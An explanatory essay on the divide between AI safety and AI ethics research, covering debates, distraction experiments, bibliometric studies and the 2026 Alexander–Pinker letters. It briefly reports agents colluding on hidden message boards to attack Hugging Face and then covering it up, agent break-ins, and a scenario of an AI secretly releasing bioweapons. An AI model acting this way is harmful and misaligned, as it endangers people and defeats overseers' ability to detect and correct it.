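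The Munk Debate was one of the very few public events at which someone made the ethicists' case about risk directly to safety researchers. Häggström took part in another in October 2023, a panel on AI takeover with Virginia Dignum, a well-known AI ethicist. He thought her arguments did not withstand scrutiny, but as her opponent he was not a neutral judge. In February 2024 Torres and the podcast host Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse spent an episode discussing where they agreed and disagreed on AI safety. Narayanan's 2025 debate with Daniel Kokotajlo could count as a fourth, though Narayanan was there mainly to forecast slow change.

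In 2023 people from both groups also held informal sessions alongside an ethics conference and a workshop run by Stuart Russell's research centre, and Stanford hosted a workshop on the social side of AI safety. Little public record of these meetings exists. Safety researchers sometimes came to ethics conferences and asked people there to justify dismissing the risk of uncontrollable AI. Such blunt questioning is normal among rationalists, but the ethicists felt interrogated and trusted their visitors less afterwards.

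The most publicised meeting, on 25 March 2025, was about whether chatbots understand language, not about risk. Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI at the Computer History Museum in California. Bubeck had led a 2023 paper at Microsoft that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4.

In Bender's best-known argument on this question, which she published with Alexander Koller in 2020, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns which messages tend to follow which and starts answering in place of one of the people. It handles small talk well, but then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never seen a stick or a bear. Bubeck judged models by what they can do, and on that measure his side's case has grown stronger since the debate. AI systems have proved theorems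 that experts had failed to prove for decades, which is hard to explain as random stitching of text. Bender can answer that succeeding at a task isn't the same as knowing what words refer to.

Whether an AI system understands anything bears on risk less than it seems to. A system that understands nothing does seem less likely to outwit people, but Russell's coffee robot is dangerous because of how it selects actions, whether or not it understands what coffee is. Bender and Bubeck could therefore have settled their disagreement completely without finding out whether AI might kill anyone.

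### Relations in 2026

The best-known ethicists haven't softened their position. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Bender described the companies' latest warnings as "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". The agent break-ins that summer didn't change Gebru's mind either. Moskovitz (2026) posted a passage from her interview with Wired that September, in which she asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" She argued that when a bridge falls down, investigators ask who built it so badly, not whether it was ethical or sentient. This repeats the 2023 reply's point about blame. A safety researcher could accept it, since calling an agent dangerous doesn't excuse the company that released it.

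In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru, who won a Right Livelihood Award that year, accused Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei of advertising faulty products as superintelligent and lobbying to police themselves. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In November she told Duran that the 2015 and 2023 letters carried a coded message that AI would bring utopia if "the good guys" controlled it and an apocalypse if anyone else did.

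Other critics of the industry have changed their position. On 14 September two left-wing American publications took opposite sides. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), in The Intercept, argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), in The Nation, argued that people should be afraid and that AI should be regulated aggressively. Its main evidence was an attack on Hugging Face, the company that Margaret Mitchell joined after Google fired her. About 1,200 OpenAI agents planned the attack together on hidden message boards, carried it out and then tried to cover it up.

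Some safety researchers now make criticisms somewhat like Gebru's. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center that published the extinction statement, warns in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that some people at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful machines and might risk human extinction to get it. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), Connor Williams criticises the movement for its closeness to AI companies, as Gebru did four years earlier. But Hendrycks still thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, an idea Gebru regards as a fantasy.

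Organisations have cooperated more easily than the leading individuals. In March, the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Pause AI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), together with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It calls for people to stay in charge of AI, which each organisation can support for its own reasons, much as Stix and Maas had proposed. Researchers have also founded an International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose conference published *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026), a study of the gap between the two fields. Most researchers in each field still ignore the other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) classed more than 95% of the papers it examined as disengaged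 from the other field.

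## Do the charges between AI safety and AI ethics hold up?

Most papers in AI safety and AI ethics ignore the other field, but people in each field make serious charges against the other. Ethicists say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, is unscientific, and serves AI companies. Safety researchers say that ethicists ignore where the technology is heading. There is some evidence on all four charges, but researchers have studied distraction far more than the rest.

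### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restated the charge as an explicit argument so that they could test each step. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation. It also helps companies steer public debate towards the future and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. If it does all this, it draws attention away from the harm AI does now.

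Swoboda and colleagues found most of these claims unsupported. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom than warnings about AI risk are. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, but they did so by playing risks down. Politicians also kept working on present problems. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias may want to spend money on cleaning training data, which may do little against an AI that seeks power. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper isn't entirely neutral.

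Some of their evidence comes from Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the safety side. In late 2023 he checked whether ethicists had lost attention or money since the risk of extinction from AI entered the news that spring. Google searches for leading ethicists and their organisations had mostly held steady or risen, and some critics gained Twitter followers faster than before. Foundations also kept funding ethics work. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation granted $1.33 million to Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, more than twice its previous grant. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In one contrary result, searches about copyright fell slightly when searches about existential risk rose.

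Grunewald thought each piece of evidence was weak on its own. All of it is hard to interpret because ChatGPT made people more interested in everything to do with AI. Ethicists gained attention, but they might have gained more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

#### The survey experiments

An experiment can get around this problem by comparing similar people who differ only in what they have just read. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits,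 and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
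|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark results that could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many will produce some striking results by luck, so they used a stricter standard of significance.

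The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. That result narrowly missed the stricter standard, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. In every group of the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make ordinary people care much less about bias or misinformation, though a small effect remains possible. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that talking about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

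The experiments can't show what happens to laws, grants or jobs. Participants could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a parliament has limited time and a foundation has a fixed budget. They also answered right after reading a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people who treat AI as human, likewise concludes that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To test the charge about lobbying, someone would have to compare what campaigners and companies asked for with what legislators added to bills or dropped from them.

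#### News and research

Warnings of extinction also take up less of the news than their critics fear. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract the negative effects of AI mentioned in English-language news from 27 countries between 2022 and 2024. Existential risks ranked fifth of six kinds of risk, ahead of only environmental ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action, and that people worry more when they hear about lost jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the warnings have had too little effect on the public to crowd out much concern about other harms.

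The charge looks stronger for research. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. The share of papers on safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% and overtook the share on ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of the 254 papers about race, three described racial harm as a safety problem.

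But ethics research was growing too. By the paper's counts, the conferences devoted to ethics accepted 138 papers in 2020 and 459 in 2025, a slightly faster rise than for all ten conferences together. Some of the contrast between the fields also comes from how Silva and Oduro defined them. They put each paper in exactly one class and defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination. A paper mainly about racial harm would almost always count as ethics, whatever its authors called it. Their figures are good evidence that safety research expanded without taking up the ethicists' subjects. It is still unknown whether safety research took money or talented people away from ethics.

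### Are claims about extinction unscientific?

*Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes a 2023 Washington Post article that called the danger "purely hypothetical" and cited critics who thought such claims "sound closer to a religion than research". *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) lists more specific complaints from critics, who say that safety researchers don't explain how AI would kill everyone, give probabilities without evidence, and make misleading comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons.

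The complaint about probabilities is fair, since nobody has measured the risk, but this doesn't make the whole case untestable. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a sceptical study of *AI 2027* and of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, traces both to the same three claims: AI will improve itself explosively, it will become superintelligent, and its goals will be lethally wrong. It says both works predict that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. This overstates *AI 2027*, whose authors thought their scenario plausible but somewhat too fast.

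Researchers can examine these claims separately. They can measure how much AI speeds up AI research, which bears on the first, and test whether models resist being switched off, which bears on the third. The forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration wrote down what an evaluator would have to find by 2030. If AI stops speeding up research, or if more capable models become reliably easier to control, the argument that AI poses an extinction risk will be weaker.

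Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, because the test would require building one. Scientists can't run a trial nuclear war either, but they can study parts of the danger, such as explosions and fallout. The comparison only partly helps safety researchers, because physicists understand those parts much better than anyone understands the goals of a future AI.

Critics also call safety research unscientific because many safety researchers publish on blogs and in preprints. That complaint is becoming outdated. Silva and Oduro counted 2,182 safety papers at peer-reviewed conferences. But most of these papers study how current models behave, and 94% rely on automated measurements. Carefully reviewed research on how to trick a chatbot is sound science, but it provides little evidence about whether AI will cause extinction.

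### Do ethicists ignore where the technology is heading?

According to Bristow and colleagues, safety researchers complain that ethicists dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI without good arguments and don't ask whether today's language models could become the basis of autonomous agents.

This charge is roughly right as a description of what ethicists study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,555 papers from the two fields and found that only safety papers tried to imagine the world after artificial general intelligence arrives. Almost all the work on AI systems that improve themselves or collude with one another was also in safety papers. But safety papers hardly ever covered working conditions, environmental damage or how people can appeal against an automated decision. Specialists leave things out, so an ethicist who studies hospital software needn't have a view on superintelligence.

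Ethicists' claims about the technology itself are weaker. Calling language models "spicy autocorrect" was a judgement about what they could do, and the proofs of 2026 don't fit it. The field has kept following the technology, though usually after products appear. Ethics conferences now include papers on AI agents and on jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into breaking its rules.

Ethicists can also answer that they don't need to predict the technology. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this reply as the "Argument from Human Frailty", which holds that AI can cause a disaster only if people are reckless, ignorant or malicious while building, using or regulating it. Society already has good reasons to restrain such people. Doing so would also reduce the risk of extinction, so society wouldn't need much separate research on AI takeover.

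This is a good case for regulating AI companies now, and the agent break-ins of 2026 support it, since companies had let poorly controlled agents reach outside systems. But it doesn't show that research on takeover is unnecessary. To know which kinds of recklessness could be fatal, someone has to study how a catastrophe might happen. A company could prevent discrimination, pay its workers fairly and publish its training data, and still build a system it can't control. Swoboda and colleagues add that the argument becomes empty if its defenders count every possible accident as human frailty, because they would then be claiming only that people should avoid mistakes.

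Some ethicists may take the danger seriously and still work on something else. Bristow and colleagues describe safety researchers as mostly utilitarian, meaning they try to protect as many people as possible, including future generations. Ethicists tend to give priority to people who are already the most burdened. Someone with that priority could put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and still choose to help people whom an algorithm has wrongly refused medical care.

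### Does safety work serve AI companies?

One version of this charge is that company leaders don't believe their own warnings. Alexander answers that researchers outside the companies are just as worried, and that many people gave up money to issue warnings. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was "gambling with our lives", probably gave up millions. In 2017, when Dario Amodei still worked at OpenAI, an adviser he had hired proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. The adviser recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money.

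This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but they could still benefit the companies. Bristow and colleagues list several benefits that don't depend on anyone's motives. Warnings make a product sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. They can also make company leaders seem like the only people competent to advise governments. And rules that apply only to extremely capable AI may not affect a company's present products, while expensive paperwork holds back smaller competitors.

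Some of these benefits are hard to demonstrate. Swoboda and colleagues argue that frightening the public would be a risky strategy for a company, since frightened voters tend to want more regulation. Former OpenAI employees also complained to the American financial regulator that the company had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from reporting safety concerns. A company that wanted to publicize the dangers would have had little reason to use such agreements.

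Safety research also helps companies more directly, by making their products better. Paul Christiano and Amodei helped invent a method for training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, partly for safety reasons. OpenAI later used this method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Research that makes AI more obedient makes it easier to sell, whether or not AI might one day kill everyone. So the charge is largely right about the effects of safety research, but its claim about motives is doubtful, and it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

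### How separate are the two fields?

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation by who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then removed papers that weren't mainly about either subject, which left 6,442. Papers whose matching terms all came from one list counted as pure safety (2,874) or pure ethics (2,959), and the other 609 counted as mixed. Roytburg and Miller classified each author in the same way, from all of that author's papers, and kept the 4,564 authors who had at least two.

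They then calculated homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethicists. The overall figure is higher because a collaboration between the two groups counts once in the total but lowers the figure for both groups. These percentages imply that out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between safety researchers, 36 between ethicists and 17 between the two groups. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about 49 would have been between the two groups.

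The divide is therefore real, but the study probably makes it look sharper than it is. More than half of the 4,564 authors had a mixed record. The three percentages are exactly consistent with every collaboration joining two safety researchers, two ethicists or one of each, which leaves no category for mixed authors. Either the calculation left them out, which would hide many of the people who connect the fields, or it assigned them to one side. The study also excludes preprints, where safety researchers publish much of their work.

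Roytburg and Miller call the connections between the fields fragile because so few people provide them. The 1% of authors with the most connections lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link a safety researcher to an ethicist. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from the shape of the network rather than the quarrel between the fields. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of pairs of a safety researcher and an ethicist but only 15.0% of pairs of ethicists, so by that measure ethicists are at least as far from one another as from safety researchers.

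#### Four ways of handling the tension

Papers can also be close or distant in content. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints, from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far it engages with the other field's positions and one for how far it combines the two fields' concerns. The scores place each paper in one of four groups.

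| Mode | What the paper does | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Discusses the other field mainly to reject it | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Disengagement | Leaves the other field's positions aside | 96% | 95% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Includes both fields' concerns but avoids their disagreements | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | States the disagreements and looks for joint work | 1.2% | 2.1% |

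Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, which fits Olle Häggström's impression that ethicists do most of the attacking. But only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers did so, and the count excludes social media, where much of the quarrel takes place. The papers were also hard to classify. When the researchers checked a sample themselves, their agreement on the two scores was at first only 0.48 and 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the reasons behind the scores and reconsidered.

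The large share of disengaged papers is less worrying than it seems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension, but a paper could also score low because it addresses an unrelated technical problem. They also point out that disengagement has advantages, such as letting researchers get on with concrete work.

#### Problems that both fields study

The two fields often work on the same problems for different reasons. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call these "bridging problems" and think researchers could share them without first agreeing on a philosophy.

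Both AI safety and AI ethics researchers study how to explain an AI system's decisions. An ethicist may want an explanation that helps a rejected loan applicant challenge the decision, while a safety researcher may want to look inside the model for signs of dangerous behaviour. Both fields also doubt whether standard tests measure what they claim to measure. Among the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, about three quarters from each field raised questions about the evidence behind claims of safety.

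The fields overlap most directly on human values. Safety researchers develop ways to train a model on people's preferences, and ethicists ask whose preferences these should be. Anyone who uses these training methods has to answer that question, and the answer has little effect until someone can build it into a system.

Safeguards can also conflict. Methods that make a language model less abusive can bias it against marginalised groups. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, lets outsiders study it and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but it also helps people who want to misuse it. Neither field can resolve such conflicts alone. Yet none of the 59 bridging papers covers how to make models resistant to attack, while a fifth of the disengaged papers do. Most cooperation so far has been on values and governance, and little has been on engineering.

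### More than two sides

All of these studies sort researchers into two fields, which Bristow and colleagues think is part of the problem. They call the two camps stereotypes and list many questions on which people's answers don't fit neatly into either. These include whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether companies should publish their models, whether AI companies hold undemocratic power, and whether competition makes the AI race unstoppable. Someone who fears extinction may still favour open models, and someone who doubts that risk may still want strict limits on AI companies. The two camps also leave out security specialists, open-source developers, people who want faster progress, and most of the world outside rich countries.

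Bristow and colleagues worry that describing the debate as two-sided could make it so. When opinions on many separate questions merge into two packages, people find it easier to stereotype opponents and harder to notice where they agree. They recommend "surprising validators", people who publicly say when the other side is right. For instance, an ethicist could acknowledge that not all excitement about AI is fraud, and a safety researcher could criticise colleagues who belittle work on discrimination.

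The argument rests on examples rather than a survey of opinions, so it doesn't show how many people fit the stereotypes. But it is compatible with the network study, because people can collaborate mostly within their own field and still disagree with one another about open models or regulation. The large number of authors with mixed records also suggests that many have interests on both sides. Someone organising a debate would do better to choose a specific question and then find people who disagree about it, because choosing one "ethicist" and one "safety researcher" may produce two people who mostly want the same laws.

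### Facts, priorities and power

How likely uncontrollable AI is is a question of fact, though a very hard one. Bristow and colleagues think it is arguably a root of the quarrel, because it affects how people judge urgency, spending and even each other's good faith. It is also a question of fact whether warnings of extinction reduce concern about bias, and whether ethicists have lost funding. Opponents can agree in advance on what evidence would answer such questions, much as Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance.

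The revised version of the podcast study by Truong and colleagues, which covers many more arguments than the first, supports this for technologists. It traces 40.1% of disagreements about existential risk to claims about causes, 25.7% to forecasts and 11.1% to values. The share for values was about 1% in the first version, so it depends heavily on the method. Some disputes about nearer harms are also factual. Forecasts accounted for almost half of the disagreements about jobs. Disputes about AI companions were more often about values and definitions, such as what counts as a real relationship, but there were too few of them to be sure of the difference.

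People who agree on the facts about AI can still disagree about priorities. Suppose an ethicist and a safety researcher agree that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone this century and will certainly harm a million people through unfair decisions this decade. They may want the next grant to go to different projects, because one gives priority to saving the most lives and the other to helping those who are already worst off. More evidence about AI won't settle that disagreement, but debate can clarify the choice and may reveal a policy that serves both aims.

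The dispute is also about who has the power to decide. AI companies write their own rules for when a model is too dangerous to release, and Silva and Oduro note that most of these rules cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not discrimination. NVIDIA and the Canadian company Cohere are exceptions. Even if ethicists won the argument that discrimination belongs in these rules, the companies could still leave it out. Changing that takes laws, or pressure from customers and employees.

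A debate can still help with one grievance about power. Some ethicists want safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of extinction benefits AI companies, whether or not the danger is real. A safety researcher could acknowledge this in a debate without changing their estimate of the risk.

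## Why do researchers decline to debate their opponents?

Researchers who disagree about AI risk seldom read each other's papers, and they debate in public even less often. Hosts are easy to find, as the blogger Scott Alexander learned in September 2026 when he challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate. Pinker refused, and they published long letters to each other instead. The letters give some of the reasons people decline, and surveys and interviews suggest others.

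### How rare are such debates?

Nobody has counted the debates about AI risk, and the total depends on the definition. A reasonable one would require specialists with opposed views, an agreed question, and enough time for each to answer the other's replies. Even on a generous reading, only about a dozen well-known exchanges since 2008 qualify, including Robin Hanson's with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Munk Debate, and those between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. There must be smaller events that few people heard about. Still, thousands of researchers publish at the main AI conferences, and hardly any of them can have debated the risk with an opponent in public.

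Much of what looks like debate does not meet this definition. In late November 2026, Pinker discussed AI on the science writer Michael Shermer's podcast, but *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) lists no guest from the other side. Pinker also exchanged emails about superintelligence with the commentator Richard Hanania. But in *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, Hanania calls Pinker and Hanson two of the smartest "anti-doomers" alive, and he already shared many of their doubts.

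Allies also argue with each other at length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, criticises Alexander in great detail over whether campaigners should mainly urge AI companies to stop on their own and raise the alarm. Both men fear AI and support a global pause, so little of their argument addresses doubts about the danger.

The small number of debates doesn't prove that many researchers refuse to debate. Most have probably never received an invitation, and those who decline one usually do so privately. The one refusal with a full public record may therefore not be typical.

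### Alexander challenges Pinker

Neither man is an AI researcher. Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*. Pinker studies language and the mind at Harvard and expressed doubts about AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. So their exchange is only indirect evidence of how the people who build or test AI behave.

On 20 September 2026, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done "enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position against someone who would push back. Alexander offered to debate him "anywhere, anytime". In another post that day, he accused Pinker of making or spreading personal attacks, such as claims that people fear AI only because they are male, or that nobody should trust them because they live unconventionally. Alexander also said he had never debated in public.

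Pinker declined six days later. *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) explains that he chose to "delope", as a duellist does when he fires into the ground to avoid the fight. He called formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport" that doesn't help anyone find out what is true. He had taken part in only one, with the writer Matt Ridley against Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton. Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he said that observers didn't find the event edifying.

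The challenge had apparently included a bet on the outcome. Pinker answered that he also valued bets, but that people should bet on checkable predictions, not on who persuades an audience. He apologised for any unintended offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity. He didn't withdraw his view that most scenarios of AI doom are preposterous, and said criticising an idea is different from insulting the person who holds it.

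Alexander replied on 6 October. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) writes that podcasters, debating societies and influencers had sent him many offers to host the event, and that some had promised to contact Pinker themselves. Although a stage and an audience were available, he had no willing opponent.

He agreed with Pinker that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he hadn't proposed one for that purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been "dishonorable", and he saw a debate as the nearest substitute for a duel, which California law forbids. He had wanted to read Pinker's words to him on stage, ask "Really?" after each sentence, and watch him squirm. He was partly joking, but anyone invited on those terms would have had good reason to decline.

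#### The argument about intelligence

Pinker had listed four arguments against the fear of superintelligence, and Alexander answered them in turn. Pinker's first argument, which he had also made to Scott Aaronson in 2022, was that intelligence isn't a quantity that can rise until it amounts to perfect knowledge of everything. He added that any intelligent system has to learn about the world by observation and experiment, which limits what it can know.

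Alexander replied that his case does not depend on anything so grand. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still and will at some point surpass people. He thinks progress will eventually level off, but sees no good reason to expect that to happen just below the human level.

He also went through Pinker's record. In 2022 the critic Gary Marcus had shown that GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave wrong answers when asked how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander expected later models to get such questions right, while Pinker, by Alexander's account, guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum easily. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI systems couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it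 will improve exponentially."

The record favours Alexander on what AI would learn to do. But the 2023 remark is weaker evidence against Pinker than the 2022 one, because doubting that progress will be exponential is different from predicting that it will stop.

Alexander argued that intelligence can be treated as a single quantity, pointing out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and across species of primates and birds. Likewise, the language models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without special training in each skill.

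This is a fair answer to the claim that abilities have nothing in common, but a less convincing one to Pinker's point about experiment. Developers train each new generation of models with more text and computing power, which would improve many skills at once whether or not they depend on a single underlying ability. And a system that excels at every test may still have to wait for the results of a drug trial. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the *AI 2027* team about much the same thing.

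#### Where the letters ended up

Pinker (2026) published his second letter, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on 23 November. It opens with an ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI quietly spreads biological weapons, then triggers them and kills almost everyone. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, which made it likelier than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. He also points out that 2027 was only about six weeks away, although he concedes that the authors' median dates were later.

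Hollis Robbins summarised both men's positions a few days later in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026). It is a satire in Rand's voice, but it identifies the main disputes clearly.

| Question | Alexander | Pinker |
|---|---|---|
| What is intelligence? | A general ability in which machines can surpass people | A mechanism suited to some problems and not others |
| Do numerical estimates of extinction mean anything? | Yes, and his own is 25–30% | No, they are "moods with decimal points" |
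| Does AI's need for chips and electricity protect people? | No, because people will hand over control of them | Yes, because people make both |
| Should anyone worry that AI might suffer? | Yes | No, he calls the concern "depraved" |

According to Robbins, both men think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. They agree less about a ban than this suggests, because Robbins also reports that Alexander sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if alignment research falls short, and Alexander supports a global pause. They already agreed on regulation before the letters, so the exchange only revealed that agreement.

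Neither Pinker nor Alexander seems to have changed his view of the risk, but they agreed that a live debate would not be a good way to find the truth. They also found at least one disagreement on which future events could provide evidence. Pinker's reassurance will look more justified than Alexander's fear if people keep control of chip factories and power stations even as AI becomes much more capable, and less justified if companies and governments hand them over to AI systems.

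Pinker and his correspondent could say far more in letters than they could have on a stage. Quillette, which published Pinker's letters, estimates that the first takes 8 minutes to read and the second 52. But because the two had never agreed on a question, the subject broadened as the letters got longer. By November it included altruism and consciousness, although whether an AI can suffer has little to do with whether it might kill everyone. Robbins complains that the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what the quarrel is about.

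### How good are the objections to staged debate?

Pinker objected that debates with a vote reduce a complicated subject to two sides, reward clever put-downs, and bring out people's urge to dominate each other, and that their results depend on who happens to be in the audience.

The Munk Debate gives some support to each of these reasons. Its motion put Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell on the same team despite their disagreement about superhuman AI, and its vote was too unreliable to show who had argued better. Time limits also favour whoever makes the simpler claim, since a misleading statement made in ten seconds can take an opponent three minutes to correct.

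These faults come from different features of the event. Audience selection matters mainly because of the vote, which an organiser can leave out. Without a vote, speakers would still feel pressure to win in front of a crowd, and the motion might still be two-sided. Pinker's case is therefore strongest against the kind of contest he had taken part in, and weaker against live argument in general.

*Who is arguing for?*, in the online magazine The Argument, defends adversarial debate as imperfect but "the best thing we have", and compares it with cross-examination in court and peer review in science. The comparison supports criticism by opponents, which Pinker also accepts, but it gives little support to a one-evening debate in a theatre. Courts have judges who exclude bad evidence, and trials can last for weeks. Reviewers write down their objections, and scientists have months to answer them.

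The Argument also describes how strong college debate teams dreaded weak opponents as well as strong ones, because judges rarely gave high marks for demolishing a terrible case. Debaters don't have this reason to prefer a good opponent when the audience votes on the winner. Someone who only wants to win in public may do best against a careless opponent, and a careful researcher may suspect that this is why they were invited.

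Alexander wanted a debate so that Pinker would have to answer for particular sentences, and that reason holds up fairly well against these objections. A letter writer can choose what to reply to, as Narayanan and Kapoor did when they declined to answer their critics point by point. On stage, an opponent or a moderator can repeat a question until the speaker answers it or obviously avoids it. This is an advantage, but it tests composure as well as honesty, so a quick talker with a bad argument can do better than a slow one with a good argument.

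### A sceptic at an AGI conference

In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who doubts that AGI is near, describes people avoiding the argument in a more ordinary setting. He compares going to a conference on the dangers of AGI with attending a service in someone else's church. The people were friendly, but they treated his doubts as a lack of imagination, of knowledge about the latest systems, or even of empathy.

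In the policy discussions he had attended, people who raised such doubts apologised for sounding like sceptics and insisted that they weren't. He thinks this made them more credible to the group but weakened their criticism. Anyone who demanded that others admit AGI was implausible risked looking unhelpful, as though they were bringing politics into a discussion among engineers.

Salvaggio's account is good evidence of how a doubter feels at such a conference, though he is one person with strong opinions and doesn't name the conference. Some of his technical claims have aged badly. In October 2025 he called AI "hopelessly stupid", and within about a year AI systems had proved several of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Some people who fear AI have described the reverse experience, in which colleagues elsewhere mocked them for mentioning the danger. People on both sides can feel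 outnumbered because they spend time in places where the other view is the norm.

#### Is it worth the time?

Salvaggio writes that nobody in AI policy wants to spend time in "an intractable battle of philosophical beliefs". People who believe AGI is coming and people who doubt it have to work on the same rules, and the officials who make those rules have little time to listen. So both sides settle on words they can accept, such as "safety" and "responsibility", which lets them get work done without arguing about whether AGI is coming.

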